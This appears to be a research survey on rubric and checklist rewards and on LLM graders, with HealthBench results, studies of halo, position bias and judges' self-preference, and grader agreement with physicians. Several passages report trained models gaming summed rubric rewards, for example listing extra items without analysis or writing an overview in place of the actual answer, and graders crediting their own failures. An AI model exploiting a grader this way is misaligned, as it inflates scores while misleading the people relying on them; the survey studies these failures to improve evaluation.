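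*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this by keeping the criteria word for word and changing only how they are combined. With the usual weighted sum, medical training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. On physician-consensus criteria held out from training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Scoring the list as a whole recovered nearly 40% of this loss. Grouping the criteria and giving credit for a group only when an answer met every criterion in it recovered a third. Cutting the answers' length by 42% made almost no difference.

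The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the effect on the reward. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When they grouped the criteria, naming the extra item no longer raised the reward.

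Grouping did almost as well as scoring the whole list, even though it required the answer to meet specific criteria. This suggests that adding up the criterion scores causes much of the harm, and that judging by overall impression isn't the only way to fix it. However, a language model scored the answers, and no clinician confirmed the result. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports a benefit from replacing the fixed sum. Its method, which learns how difficult each criterion is and how well each separates good answers from bad ones, raised the average score by 1.7 points.

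### The same judge with and without a checklist

A fairer comparison would use one judge and change only whether it scores the answer against a list. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. The same model then scored two answers to each instruction from 0 to 100 on every item, averaging 25 attempts per item. When a program could test an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the answer with the higher weighted total. For comparison, the same judge gave each answer one overall score, also averaged over 25 attempts, using a nearly identical prompt without a checklist.

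The table also includes Skywork, a preference model that ranked fourth on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows explicit instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of another model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Overall score | Checklist | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
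| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

Training with the checklist raised all five evaluation scores, whereas training with the same judge's overall score lowered all five, some only slightly. One example from the training data suggests why. A user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0.

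This result supports the verifier view better than those of Gunjal and colleagues do, because each item received its own score and a formula combined the scores. Some of the gain came from programs, but without them the checklist still raised the FollowBench score from 71.4 to 73.8. Extra computation may also have helped, since the judge scored every item 25 times and the checklist method therefore used many more judgments per answer.

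The comparison with Skywork suggests that the checklist is not just a weaker preference model in disguise. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the checklist chose correctly 80.7% of the time and Skywork 89.9%. As a training reward, however, the checklist did better on all three instruction-following benchmarks, while Skywork did better on the two benchmarks based on preferences, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Each reward did better on the kind of test it most resembles, whereas a checklist that was only a worse predictor of preferences should have trained a worse model on every benchmark.

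Viswanathan and colleagues couldn't rely on specific checklist items alone. In early experiments, rewarding checklist completion sometimes led the model to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. So they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and match its context and tone. This requirement calls for a judgment of quality, and they gave it the maximum weight.

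### Do lists make graders more accurate?

Gunjal and colleagues argue that rubrics help small graders most. They tested this on 3,027 pairs of answers, each with one clinician-approved answer and a version that OpenAI's o3 model had deliberately made worse. Graders rated both answers from 1 to 10. A rubric made graders of every size more likely to rate the approved answer higher, and the smallest graders improved most. The best rubrics were based on reference answers. If these were the same approved answers, as seems likely, the rubric described one of the two answers in each pair and gave it an advantage. People only checked that the altered answers were worse, though Gunjal and colleagues call the result alignment with human preferences.

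Their training results show a less regular pattern. Using a rubric instead of a plain rating raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 points when the grader was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gain was 0.1 points with the 14-billion version, 0.8 with the 32-billion version and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The smallest grader benefited most, but that one model provides most of the evidence that small graders benefit more in general.

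Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found weaker benefits. They didn't train a policy. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and gave them to eight graders, GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each grader answered every item and then gave an overall verdict. When choosing the better of two answers, six of the eight graders did worst with no checklist, although small models improved only slightly with one. Checklists gave no consistent benefit when graders scored one answer from 1 to 5, which is closer to what a training grader does. Every grader got both its best and its worst results with some kind of checklist, so a badly chosen one could be worse than none.

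Another experiment used a checklist only when a grader's repeated verdicts disagreed. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of grader and checklist method when graders compared pairs of answers, but in none when they scored answers individually.

However, the human scores in this study are a doubtful standard. Different experts' ratings of single answers correlated at only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones. Furuhashi and colleagues also reviewed checklist items that lowered a grader's agreement with people, and judged more than 85% of them sound. A grader that applies a sound criterion correctly can therefore agree less with human ratings than one that ignores it. The study is good reason to doubt that checklists reliably bring graders closer to human scores, but it can't show whether the graders applied the items correctly.

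### What human experts made of the results

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks scored by language models, but Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used human judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans for 6,872 goals from machine learning papers. For each goal, a language model that could read the paper wrote a rubric, which a second model cut to ten items. A frozen copy of the original Qwen model graded the plans, so its advantage over the model being trained came from the rubric and a reference solution, both based on the paper.

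For each item, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and efficient in cost and effort, and listed any it violated. An item counted as satisfied only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of satisfied items, with a penalty for plans over 750 words.

Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and the work took 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of judgments. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the untrained model's plan twice. Average scores rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan.

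This is the best evidence that rubric training can produce work that experts think is better. It doesn't show that separate criteria beat an overall score, because the experts compared the trained model with an untrained one, not with a model trained on ratings.

A comparison of rewards on a smaller model addresses that question more directly. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator, the full reward raised the share of satisfied items from 12.0% to 29.7%. Using only the general guidelines gave 20.9%, and using only the paper's rubric, with the grader asked simply whether the plan addressed each item, gave 19.8%. The best result required both specific requirements and general judgments of quality, much as Viswanathan and colleagues had to add a general requirement to their checklists. The evaluator probably applied the same guidelines as the full reward, which would exaggerate the full reward's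 advantage. In a separate run, also showing the grader a reference solution raised the result only from 20.0% to 21.7%, presumably because the rubric already contained much of the useful information in the paper.

The grader also missed a weakness that the experts noticed. As training went on, it scored the plans as more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored them as less efficient. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100 because, after about step 120, the training grader's overall scores kept rising without a matching rise in Claude's. Even at step 100, the experts considered the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons, and often found it more complicated than necessary.

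## Do a grader's verdicts follow the criterion and the answer, or irrelevant cues?

A policy's final score depends on the rubrics, the training method and the grader's errors, so it is hard to tell from training results why a grader gave credit. A simpler approach is to test a fixed grader for sensitivity and invariance on answers from models that were never trained against it.

### Reversing the answer or the criterion

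In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader's verdict changes when a reply that meets a criterion is replaced by one that misses it. They took one criterion from each of 500 HealthBench conversations. For each criterion, Mistral-7B, a small language model, wrote one reply meant to meet it and another meant to miss it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then judged each reply separately. The table shows its verdicts on the 493 valid pairs.

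| Reply written to meet the criterion | Reply written to miss it | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| met | not met | 37.7% |
| not met | met | 17.8% |
| met | met | 21.7% |
| not met | not met | 22.7% |

A grader that checks the answer against the criterion should produce only the pattern in the first row, which coin tosses would produce in 25% of pairs. Qwen gave the intended verdict on about 60% of individual replies. The answer affected the verdict, but not by much.

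The second row is strange because a grader that ignored the answer would give both replies the same verdict rather than reversing them. HealthBench's negative criteria, which describe faults, may explain some of these cases, since a small model may output "not met" simply because the reply is bad. Some of the replies Mistral wrote may also have done the opposite of what they were meant to do. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, but acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed replies may have contributed.

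They then kept the reply fixed and had Mistral reverse the criterion in 1,000 conversations. The verdict flipped for 16.8% of replies from Gemma and 32.2% from Llama, both small models. The judge marked both the criterion and its reverse as not met for 82.4% of Gemma's replies and 64.7% of Llama's, and both as met for only 0.8% and 3.1%. A grader that credited anything plausible would have passed both versions.

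Some of these double rejections may be correct. If the reverse of "advises against flying" is "encourages the patient to fly", a reply to the root canal patient that never mentions the trip meets neither criterion. Exactly one must hold only if the reverse is a strict negation, such as "does not advise against flying". Small models' replies leave a lot out, so the flip rates probably overstate the judge's errors.

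The more serious limitation is that Bagaria and colleagues tested only one judge, with 7 billion parameters, though they write that model capacity isn't the problem. Stronger models do far better on at least some criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* had 12 models read computer programs and decide whether each would pass a given test. Gemma 3 4B was right 46% of the time and GPT-5 97%. GPT-4.1 also spotted most of the incomplete answers in Zhang's experiment when it checked for each part of the reference. The 37.7% therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of rubric graders, but it matters for low-budget training runs, since Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader.

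### Predicting the verdict without the answer

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small text classifier to predict Qwen's verdict from the criterion alone, without the conversation or the reply. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model wrote the replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "met" verdicts and the accuracy on "not met" verdicts, so guessing scores 50%. The classifier also did better than chance on ResearchRubrics, a set of rubrics for research questions outside medicine. If the criterion's wording largely determines the verdict, Qwen may be making little use of the reply.

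However, a perfect grader's verdicts would be predictable too, because some criteria are harder to meet and their wording shows it. Answers will fail a criterion that asks for a specific drug at the correct starting dose more often than one that asks for general advice to see a doctor. The criteria that Qwen marked as not met were longer on average, which fits this explanation, since longer criteria tend to ask for more. HealthBench also reuses some criteria across conversations, so the classifier may have learned how often a particular criterion is marked as met.

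Bagaria and colleagues recognised that difficulty could explain the result, and ran the reversal experiments partly to rule it out. But the reversed answers give no sign that the criterion's wording determined the verdict. If it had, the judge, Qwen, would have given both replies in a pair the same verdict more often than expected by chance. Qwen passed 59% of the replies written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to miss it. At those rates, unrelated verdicts would match in 48% of pairs, but Qwen's matched in 44%. Qwen made many errors, but they don't seem to come from a fixed response to each criterion.

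### Does one verdict affect another?

Ten criteria provide ten pieces of evidence only if the grader's impression of one doesn't influence its verdict on the next. Educational researchers call this influence the halo effect and have studied it for decades in people who mark essays.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in language models and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies. A statistical model removed the effects of essay quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each competency. Without halo, what remained of a judge's five scores would be uncorrelated. The correlation averaged .264 and ranged from .15 to .49 across judges.

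It is hard to say whether that is high, because Sunkavalli's two comparisons with human raters disagree. The first used trained raters who had marked English essays on other rubrics. The human raters' halo was close to zero on one set of essays and .26 on another, so the models looked worse on average. In a later check, the models scored those same English essays on the same traits, and Sunkavalli analysed people and models together. This time the models' median halo was lower than that of either human rater on both sets. It was .19 on one set, against .36 and .47 for the humans, and .37 on the other, against .53 and .59.

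The people's measured halo had risen although their marks hadn't changed, so the measure depends heavily on which other raters are in the analysis. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved and notes that the check was made only after the first result was known. The .264 is evidence that models blend criteria to some extent, but not that they do so more than trained people. The marks were on a scale, and a yes-or-no question about a stated item may leave less room for a general impression to affect the answer.

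Differences in severity were much clearer. Given the same essays and rubric, the harshest and most lenient models scored 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Yet all 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores, between .47 and .56. On the English essays, the models' average scores were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. The rubric evidently didn't specify how good an essay must be to earn each mark, and each model applied its own standard.

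GRPO training cancels out a constant difference in severity between graders. Severity matters more with yes-or-no criteria, because a harsh grader may fail all 16 answers to a prompt and leave the policy nothing to learn from.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested yes-or-no verdicts for a similar problem by having judges assess the same HealthBench answers with each criterion in its own call, and again with all the criteria in one call. Qwen3-32B's two sets of verdicts matched on 88.7% of criteria, but they matched on every criterion for only 36% of answers. Scattered changes can explain the lower figure, because if 11% of verdicts change at random, only about 30% of answers with ten criteria will have no changes. Variation between runs doesn't explain the changes, because every model's verdicts matched at least 98% of the time when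 the same assessment was repeated.

Grading criteria together instead of separately changed scores more when the rubric was longer. On science questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores differed between the two methods by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations also changed its scores, and only 20% of answers kept the same score on every original criterion.

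Besides spreading a good impression from one criterion to the rest, joint judging can raise some scores while lowering others. In one example, when Qwen3-14B scored all the criteria together for an answer about business ethics, the comprehension score rose from 3 to 4 and the factuality score fell from 3 to 2. A halo effect alone would have moved both scores in the same direction.

### Does the order of the options matter?

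When a grader chooses from a list of described scores, as in a multiple-choice question, a score's position in the list can affect the choice. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on a five-point scale. They listed the score descriptions in ten orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A grader without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time.

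On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. So no single order is neutral for every judge. Changing the order changed which answer ranked highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Half of the ten orders ran the scale upward from some starting point, and half ran it downward. The percentages are averages over all ten, so they measure how much a judge favors a position, not the effect of reversing the scale.

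A scale with only two options doesn't avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with two, three, five and nine options and found bias on every scale. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options. The two-option scale described each score in words, whereas HealthBench's grader only returns true or false, so the size of the effect may differ for HealthBench's grader.

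### Do graders favour their own answers?

Whether an answer meets a criterion doesn't depend on who wrote it, so authorship is a good test of whether a grader responds to irrelevant cues. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 12 models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers and their own. Two of the benchmarks have criteria that a program can check, so we can tell exactly when a judge gave credit wrongly. IFEval contains instructions such as using no commas, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with unit tests.

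Let O(J, G) be the share of model G's failed criteria that judge J marks as met. The study then measures self-preference as

R(J) = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over models G from other families

A value of 1 means the judge gives its own answers no special treatment. At 1.5, the judge is 50% more likely to wrongly credit its own failures than those of unrelated models. The table shows GPT-5 and the largest model tested from each family. It includes HealthBench, where the majority verdict of five models replaces the program's verdict.

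| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The IFEval evidence is weak. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, were significantly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is uncertain enough to be compatible with no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, half the judges had ratios above 1.5, and GPT-5's was about 20.

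GPT-5 can have a large ratio without passing most of its own failures, because a judge that rarely gives other models wrong credit needs only a modest number of errors on its own answers to produce one. Overall, GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly. A strong model's failures are also harder to spot than a weak model's, so the researchers grouped programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio remained between about 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

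This adjustment can't remove a blind spot specific to GPT-5. If GPT-5 overlooked a bug while writing a program, it may well overlook the same bug when judging it, without favouring its own work in any other sense. But another result from the study suggests that recognition also matters. When nine open models were asked whether they had written each answer, their combined LiveCodeBench ratio was 1.88 for their own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. Under either explanation, a developer who uses a copy of the policy as the grader, as Goel and colleagues did, can't rely on it to judge its own failures, even when a program could check the criterion.

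Judges commonly favor their own replies, but not all do. One study using HealthBench compared each judge's scores with the majority's, after subtracting the judge's average leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave its own replies nearly 11 points too many out of 100, and GPT-5 gave its own 4.6 too many. Gemma gave less than 2 extra points to Llama's replies, which the majority scored lower, so generosity to weak replies doesn't fully explain the extra points it gave itself. Both Llama models were less likely to give wrong credit to their own replies than to other models' replies.

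Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy, and on negative criteria than on positive ones. Criteria in conversations about emergency referrals were also vulnerable to it, which is worrying because a missed referral can do serious harm.

### What happens when the answer has a label?

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated authorship from writing style by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then rated all the selections for originality, coherence and two other qualities, on scales from 1 to 7.

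Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Much of this was deserved, since other judges also rated the best selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for quality and severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, judges favored their own selections by an average of 0.003 points.

They then labelled the selections as "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own, and all ten judges shifted in this direction. The selection's true source made almost no difference. In a follow-up with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall ratings by 0.20 points but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12, so the label doesn't simply make judges more generous.

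The absence of self-preference without labels doesn't necessarily contradict the LiveCodeBench results, because the tasks differ. A list of ready-made sentences contains no bugs for its author to overlook and little that would help a model recognise its own work. Chae and colleagues also asked for ratings of taste, which have no correct value, so their result doesn't show how far a label would change a verdict on whether a reply recommends 150 mEq.

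Explicit labels are easy to leave out, and HealthBench's standard grading prompt doesn't include one. A reply can still describe its own author, for instance as an experienced physician, but Chae and colleagues tested different labels.

### Tone, confidence and length

There is much less evidence on tone and confidence. None of the experiments above tested replies rewritten to sound warmer or more certain with the same facts. Wolfe warns that model judges in general favour longer answers, but a grader that looks for one stated item may be less affected. The harmless paraphrases in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* barely changed the reward, but they may not have changed how confident the replies sounded.

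*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* provides some indirect evidence that graders are biased towards length. On both HealthBench and LiveCodeBench, judges showed more self-preference when their own answers were longer. But the researchers sorted existing answers by length instead of lengthening them, and they suggest that long answers may be harder to evaluate. A longer answer may also deserve more credit because it covers more of the rubric. To show a bias towards length, an experiment would have to add text that meets no further criteria and find that the verdicts still improve.

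### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

HealthBench's grader writes a short reason with each verdict. If the reason determines the verdict, a developer can find grading errors by reading the reasons. But if the model would reach the same verdict without writing the reason, the reason could be a plausible justification that has little to do with how the model decided.

Some indirect evidence comes from models that give no reasons for their verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All five judged about 5,000 pairs of answers and criteria that humans had also judged.

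Written reasoning rarely kept the language models from repeating errors that the decision models, which don't write out reasons, had made confidently. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

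Many of these errors are debatable, though. In the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with one another about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a reasonable answer that the majority of raters didn't choose. Shared training data could also lead all the models to make the same mistakes, whether or not they write reasons. The Decider learned partly from labels produced by another OpenAI model.

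Agreement between a written reason and a verdict doesn't show that the reason caused the verdict, either. In the business ethics example, Qwen3-14B's comments became harsher and its factuality score fell when it judged the criteria together. The comments may have lowered the score, or the same interference may have affected both. A direct test would change the written reason, keep the answer and the criterion the same, and check whether the verdict changed.

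### What the usual remedies fix

Grading each criterion in a separate call keeps the other criteria from affecting its verdict. In Sunkavalli's study, this cut the median halo across six inexpensive judges from .31 to .16, although one judge didn't improve.

Judging criteria separately isn't always more accurate, however. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* measured how often models agreed with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench when they judged criteria separately or together. Qwen3-32B agreed slightly more often when it judged them separately (83.0% against 81.5%), but Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it judged them together (77.3% against 72.9%), as did Llama-3.1-8B. Related criteria may sometimes provide useful context.

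Separate calls also don't reduce a judge's preference for its own answers, which on IFEval was slightly higher with one criterion per call than with all of them together. Another option is to train a judge so that its verdicts from grading all criteria together match those from separate calls. With this training, the share of science answers on which all of Qwen3-8B's joint and separate scores matched rose from 22% to 59%, but the judge also learns to repeat any errors in its separate verdicts.

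Adding verdicts helps most with order effects. Among the judges that benefited from several orders, Xu and colleagues found that five orders gave about 85% of the improvement that ten did, and that random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Repeating the same call helps less. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable, but on three of four sets of English essays the averages were still less accurate than a second trained person's scores.

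A committee of models from different families addresses self-preference more directly. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five such models lowered the ratio for GPT-5's answers from about 20 to 4. The remaining self-preference is hard to remove because judges from different developers make some of the same errors. Even on tests that every model's program had failed, where the only correct verdict was "not met", the five judges wrongly passed the same failures more often than chance would predict. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried combining judges, but no combination was significantly more accurate than the best individual judge they compared.

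Stronger judges make fewer errors on hard criteria, as the LiveCodeBench results show. But a larger model can still have more position bias, as Gemma-3-27B did compared with the 12-billion-parameter version. Stronger models can also still make the errors that other models share. When Rao and Callison-Burch used a more expensive model from each of the three developers, the language models still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

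More reasoning can leave a judge's remaining errors more concentrated on its own answers. With high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, while its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the increase may not be real, but the results show no sign that reasoning reduced self-preference. When a grader is related to the policy, switching to one from another model family would be better than letting the same grader reason for longer, especially if training can amplify the remaining errors.

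## Does agreement with physicians show that a grader is checking facts?

Developers usually defend a rubric grader by showing that its verdicts match those of experts. They ask physicians whether an answer meets a criterion, put the same question to the grader, and count how often the two agree. OpenAI's comparison for HealthBench used 60,896 physician verdicts.

Simple agreement would be a misleading measure, because physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of these verdicts. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used macro-F1, which gives the two verdicts equal weight. For each verdict v,

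F1(v) = 2a / (2a + d)

where a is the number of times the physician and the grader both gave verdict v, and d is the total number of times they disagreed. Macro-F1 is the average of F1("met") and F1("not met").

Suppose a physician marks 77 of 100 answers as met and 23 as not met, and the grader agrees on 68 of the 77 and 12 of the 23. They disagree 20 times, so F1 is 136/156 = 0.87 for "met" and 24/44 = 0.55 for "not met", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.71. The grader that marks every answer as met scores only 0.44.

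Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, scored 0.709, almost the same as the grader in this example. Other patterns of errors can produce the same score, but the grader in the example got it despite giving credit to 11 of the 23 answers that the physician failed.

Physicians don't agree with one another much more than the grader agrees with them. Macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, repeated the comparison on 3,000 randomly chosen examples and got 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians and 0.681 between physicians.

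### Why do physicians disagree?

Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion. Two physicians who each passed 77% of answers at random would disagree in about 35%, so the real physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that estimates each criterion's and each physician's general tendency towards a verdict of "met". Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variance in verdicts, differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The small share for physicians means that few of them can have been much stricter than the rest.

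Only part of the 81.8% is disagreement between physicians. Some answers meet a criterion and others don't, so much of the variance would remain even if physicians never disagreed. When physicians differ on 22% of cases, the average variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so by this rough calculation disagreement about the same case makes up around 60% of the total, and real differences between answers to the same criterion make up a little over 20%.

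The study found little that predicted which cases physicians would dispute. The choice of criterion explained 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, and a model given the full text of each case predicted disputes no better than chance. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain (2.55 times the odds). When the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

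The result for medical uncertainty gives the verifier view some support. Physicians can apparently agree on whether an answer handles an unsettled question properly without settling the question. Value-laden wording is common in these criteria, and physicians disagreed more about the more normative ones, but this explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so a dispute is usually a tie, and any grader must contradict one of them. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the score of 0.709 is best explained by these disputes, not by a weakness of GPT-4.1. That can't be the whole explanation if OpenAI calculated the score over all the verdicts together. A grader that agreed with the physicians in every undisputed case would then score between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it voted in the disputed ones, so GPT-4.1 must also have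 contradicted many pairs of physicians who agreed. However, two physicians can agree by luck, and a third might have sided with the grader.

### Results from China and Japan

Three papers made similar comparisons. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had two groups of Chinese physicians judge the same answers and collected 82,500 verdicts from each group. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Two physicians graded an answer to each conversation, and a review group that included physicians settled their differences. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared its grader with the majority vote of three Chinese physicians on 1,296 verdicts.

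The table gives macro-F1 throughout. Hisada and colleagues call their measure balanced F1, which appears to be the same thing.

| Study | Grader | Compared with | Grader's score | Physicians' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Individual physicians | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Two groups of physicians | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' verdicts | Two groups of physicians | 0.826 | 0.772 |
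| Hisada and colleagues | Nine configurations | Verdicts after review | 0.795–0.851 | 0.756 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Their own grading agent | Majority of three physicians | 0.930 | 0.904 |

Most of these graders match physicians at least as well as physicians match one another. However, the Japanese comparison favors the graders, because Hisada and colleagues compared them with verdicts from which a review had removed individual slips, but compared the physicians only with each other. Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because they compared each physician with a reference based on the other two and had a fourth physician settle disagreements. They still caution against concluding that the grader is better than physicians at judging the use of evidence.

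A grader can also reach the physicians' level because physicians start to agree less with one another. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and language models wrote rubrics that were used to rank the same clinical notes. In the first four experiments, the clinicians' rankings correlated better with one another (median values of 0.47 to 0.57) than with the models' rankings (0.34 to 0.44). In the last three, the correlation between clinicians and models (0.42 to 0.46) matched or exceeded the correlation among clinicians (0.38 to 0.43). The models had improved a little, but much of the gap closed because the clinicians agreed less, possibly because most of the notes were now good and therefore harder to rank.

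Graders can also agree with one another more than with physicians. In *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), three language models and a panel of physicians graded the same answers to 200 real online consultations in China. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the models' agreement was 0.87 to 0.89 with one another and 0.81 to 0.83 with the panel. The physicians awarded 59.5% of the points on average, and the models awarded 49% to 53%. Most of the difference came from criteria that award points for something good in an answer.

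GPT-5.1 was similarly strict in the study by Zheng and colleagues, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The answers that divided the physicians were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. A physician who passes such an answer may have correctly judged what a patient would understand from it, or may have credited it for advice it doesn't contain because it sounds right. In the second case, the stricter grader is correct, but marking the criterion as unmet lowers its agreement score.

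### Agreement for different reasons

A grader and a physician can also give the same verdict for different reasons. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether language models can detect when an answer to a patient leaves out something important for safety. In one example, both the clinician and the model judged an answer incomplete. The clinician said it lacked a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model's output listed a missing mention of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and missing advice on when to seek help. When model and clinician both judged an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

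The models' verdicts often didn't match the clinicians' either. On 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, the best model ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The best figure on HealthBench was 66%, but GPT-4.1 produced the "clinician" verdicts there by applying the physicians' criteria to a set of ideal answers.

These results are weak evidence of how well a grader applies a stated criterion, because most of the models had to identify what was missing on their own. When they received HealthBench's criteria, the figure rose to 85–93%. DeLucia and colleagues rightly excluded that comparison as circular, since GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the verdicts the models were meant to match. A grader has far fewer possible reasons for its verdict on a criterion that names the warning about weights than on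 the question "is this answer complete?" But it can still give the right verdict because the answer seems careless, without looking for the warning.

### Why agreement can't separate the two views

A preference model trained on physicians' judgments of whether criteria are met learns to predict those judgments. Such a model is trained to agree with physicians, so a high agreement score can't show that a grader is checking facts rather than predicting what physicians would decide.

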